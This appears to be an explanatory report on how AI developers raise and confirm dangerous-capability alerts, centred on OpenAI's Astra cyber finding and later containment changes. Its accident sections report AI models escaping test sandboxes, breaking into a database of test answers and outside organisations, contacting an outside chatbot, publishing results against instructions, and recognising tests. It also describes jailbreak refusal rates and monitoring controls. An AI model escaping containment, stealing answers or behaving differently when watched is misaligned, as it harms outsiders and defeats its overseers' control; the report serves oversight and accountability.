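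Almost a year after the first alert, Google still placed its models below the critical level. This doesn't make the alert a mistake, because Google deliberately sets the alert threshold well below the danger. But 11 out of 12 is close to the top of one test and zero out of 13 is the bottom of the other, so the two scores are of very little use for judging how much of the margin is left. The number of stages the model completed in each harder challenge would be more informative.

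Google also changed the definition of the critical level between the two reports. By November, it had replaced the tenfold cut in costs with a test of whether a model gave attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google considers the new definition closer to the real risk, and it may be, but outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old level.

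### Precautions for biology in 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) explains that these protect against theft of the model's files and against universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer almost anything it would normally refuse. The paper quotes Anthropic's finding of "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway", though the company did not think the model posed major new risks.

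OpenAI said in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, and described plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. In July, it applied its High safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. Both companies acted as a precaution, before they had established that their models could do what the thresholds describe. Nobody seems to have published a later finding on whether either model could.

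Google similarly could not rule out at first that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but further analysis convinced it that the model had not. In November, Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on questions about laboratory work and about equally well on a test of virology troubleshooting, but it did not set off the alert. By then, Google had revised its criteria to reflect real-world harm more closely.

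The revision has some merit. Google's experts found that the newer model's answers were generally accurate but contained little that was not already online and too little detail for someone with modest resources to act on. Outside testers found that the model could save trained people time but was of little use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less training. A test score alone would not have shown that difference. However, Google chose the new criteria for reviewing its own model.

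Biological alerts are harder to confirm than cyber ones because an evaluator can watch a model break into a test computer but cannot ask volunteers to make a pathogen. The closest substitute is a trial in which novices attempt relevant laboratory work with or without a model's help. Panoplia Laboratories ran one, with random assignment and a comparison group that had only the internet. The preliminary results were one reason Google thought Gemini 3 Pro would not give novices dangerous help. But the trial tested an earlier Gemini model, so Google had to infer the result for the new one.

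### Astra: from suspicion to finding in 25 days

OpenAI's alert about Astra is the only one in the table that the company later confirmed. After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI decided on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

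OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests, and planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test it.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

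OpenAI's definition of Critical requires such attacks on *many* well-protected systems, or new attack strategies that a model devises and carries out from a broad instruction. The company describes only a few successes, so it relied on judgement to extrapolate from a few systems to many. These successes are still much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, because they involved new flaws in real software.

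The 25 days between the suspicion and the finding gave OpenAI time to strengthen its safeguards before release, but Astra presumably already had the ability on the day of the alert. OpenAI's earlier High classification was closer to an advance warning. The company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, six months before the Astra alert.

By September, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 attempts still got past Astra's refusals, leaving other safeguards to stop them. Business Standard reported in November that Anthropic had warned against relying on refusal rates, because a model that refuses a single request may comply over a longer conversation.

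The precautions delayed training and risked disrupting customers' work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August. The alert was not the only reason for these delays, because OpenAI was also responding to a serious accident in July. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might block customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

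At first, OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced security work. It wanted to widen access for defenders later, and its *Safety* news page lists the launch of GPT-6 Cyber, a security agent, on 5 November, so the most restrictive period was probably quite short.

### Which kind of evidence raised the alert

Google's cyber alerts combine all three kinds of evidence. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google ran each challenge between 10 and 200 times and applied a best-case rule, counting the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. It then compared the number of solved challenges with a preset threshold. Finally, experts reviewed the results and decided whether the model had reached the critical level.

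The number of attempts can change the result. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Google varied the number of attempts by model and difficulty, so part of the rise from six hard challenges solved to 11 could reflect more attempts rather than more ability. Publishing the number of attempts for each challenge would settle this.

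Google first judged machine-learning research ability by the median result, whereas its cyber tests used the best case. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged roughly 10% to 30% of an expert's performance on RE-Bench, but its best attempts sometimes matched or beat the human-written reference solution. Because the median was poor, Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level for speeding up AI research. The best-case rule would have made the same model look much closer to the threshold. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google moved towards best-case testing in machine-learning research too. It estimated the best score from 16 two-hour attempts on most tasks, and the total still fell well short of the alert threshold.

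Benchmarks and expert assessments raised the suspicion about Astra, and the attacks on real software did most to confirm it. OpenAI has not published a score that would have triggered the alert automatically. The biological cases relied even more on experts, who had to judge whether an accurate answer would help a novice in practice.

None of these companies says that a rising trend set off an alert, though Google's thresholds do rely on an assumption about trends. Google sets them so that if a model stays below one, the company can assume no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level.

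### When every new model raises the alarm

An alert is informative only if some models don't set it off. Suppose one in ten new models is dangerous. If an alert goes off for every dangerous model and half of the harmless ones, a model that sets it off has about an 18% chance of being dangerous, up from 10%. If the alert goes off for every model, the chance stays at 10%.

Coulton (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a High cyber risk. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro all passed the cyber alert threshold. In 2025, Google answered the alert with a new response plan. After the next two models, it mainly said it would continue to apply safeguards, but the earlier alerts led it to do extra testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

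"Cannot rule out" can still be a good reason to keep safeguards in place. If nobody can show that a new model is harmless, a company can make strong safeguards the default and relax them when better evidence arrives, without raising a new alarm each time. Repeated alerts become a problem when staff, customers or governments are expected to take new action at every announcement and find that nothing has changed since the last one.

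The Astra announcement avoided this problem because it concerned a higher level, Critical. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical, so people could tell that something had changed. The new label also had different consequences, since the framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. Google's 13 harder challenges could also make a change noticeable, because a first complete success on one of them would stand out even though the old threshold no longer separates Google's models.

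When a company raises an alert, it could also say what evidence would lead it to withdraw the alert and when it expects to have that evidence. Two "cannot rule out" judgements in the table have a published outcome. OpenAI confirmed its judgement about Astra in 25 days, and Google withdrew the one about Deep Think. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often such alerts are right, but a longer record would help people decide how seriously to take the next alert.

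### Accidents during the tests

Evaluators often test a version of a model without the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests, so that they can find out the most it can do. Removing these safeguards also removes some of the protection if the model does something nobody asked for.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a cyber evaluation. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into a database that included the test answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had also got into parts of OpenAI's research systems.

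Other testers had accidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, three Claude models reached the internet from an evaluation and hacked outside organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute then disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had carried out "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations during testing.

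OpenAI's preset thresholds did not require safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol during internal testing, when the accident happened. OpenAI had classified the model as High, and its framework required safeguards at that level before release but not during development. A model may therefore be able to harm outsiders before it reaches the level at which the framework requires safeguards during development.

OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the accident. If so, users of the released model were safer than outsiders were during the test. Evaluators can't leave those safeguards on without measuring them along with the model's ability, so they have to put protections in the environment around the model instead.

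OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then restored each kind of work once that work met new isolation rules. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious warning is false. OpenAI also promised to recommend security measures to outside organisations that run high-risk tests.

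OpenAI built a new test from the hardest tasks in the July evaluation to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra might have recognised the test, so the result can't justify weaker isolation. In December, РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reported OpenAI's warning that models can recognise the patterns of fixed tests and adapt their answers.

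On 20 September, a model in training found another gap in OpenAI's network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the timeline. Monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, much longer than the half hour OpenAI's August procedure allows for a serious warning. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

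OpenAI has since introduced a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The system will help when staff have decided to stop the output but can't do so quickly, though it won't shorten the time they take to decide.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

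| Stage | How people use the model | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees' everyday work | The model's own training, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by customers and the public | The model's own training, filters and later investigation |

During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model to behave well, so it keeps the model offline and monitors everything it writes. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of this isolation to find weaknesses. Research can be riskier than public use in some respects, because the models have not finished their safety training and sometimes work in very large groups, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI used at once in one mathematics project.

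Internal deployment is a large step because it gives the model access to the internet and to OpenAI's messages and source code. Before allowing it, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions, partly by replaying records of real programming work. Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests, reviews any warnings from internal use, and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

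These reviews rely less on a single capability threshold than the original framework did. A model can be held back for lack of evidence that it is safe, even if it has not reached a new danger level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* notes that OpenAI accepts this process will slow its releases.

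The July accident began in research, so the reviews would have been more relevant to it than a capability alert. But OpenAI still decides what evidence is sufficient.

### Precaution or self-policing

OpenAI defends its conduct by saying that it announced its suspicions about Astra before it had confirmed them, delayed valuable work and restricted a product it could have sold more widely. Matt Sayar of the security firm ArmorCode told Infosecurity Magazine that slower releases were one way to avoid disaster, although organisations still had to repair their own systems. The record gives OpenAI's defence some weight, because companies that only reached convenient conclusions would not have raised these alerts.

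John Strand of Black Hills Information Security objected that AI companies had been warning others about the need for safeguards for more than a year without putting them in place themselves. Newman and colleagues want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds as well as check them, pointing out that food and drug manufacturers are not allowed to be the sole judges of whether their own products are safe.

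Google's revised criteria are the best evidence here for that argument. The change may have been correct, but an independent body could have tested Gemini 3 Pro against both definitions and published the results. Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose problems. Transformer reports that OpenAI waited at least ten weeks before disclosing another incident, in which an internal model published its own test results online against instructions. The July break-in might not have counted as a reportable incident under the AI safety laws of California, New York or Illinois.

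Nick Mo of Ridge Security Technology objected on different grounds, arguing that freely downloadable models already have similar abilities, so restrictions on Astra mostly hinder legitimate customers. If he is right about the abilities, the precautions achieved little. But Astra did far better than OpenAI's previous model in the company's tests, and Mo offered no comparable measurements of downloadable models.

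Outside scrutiny has increased since then. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will examine parts of the company's safety work from the inside. METR, for example, will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

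In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme falls well short of this. Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

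thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms for Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.
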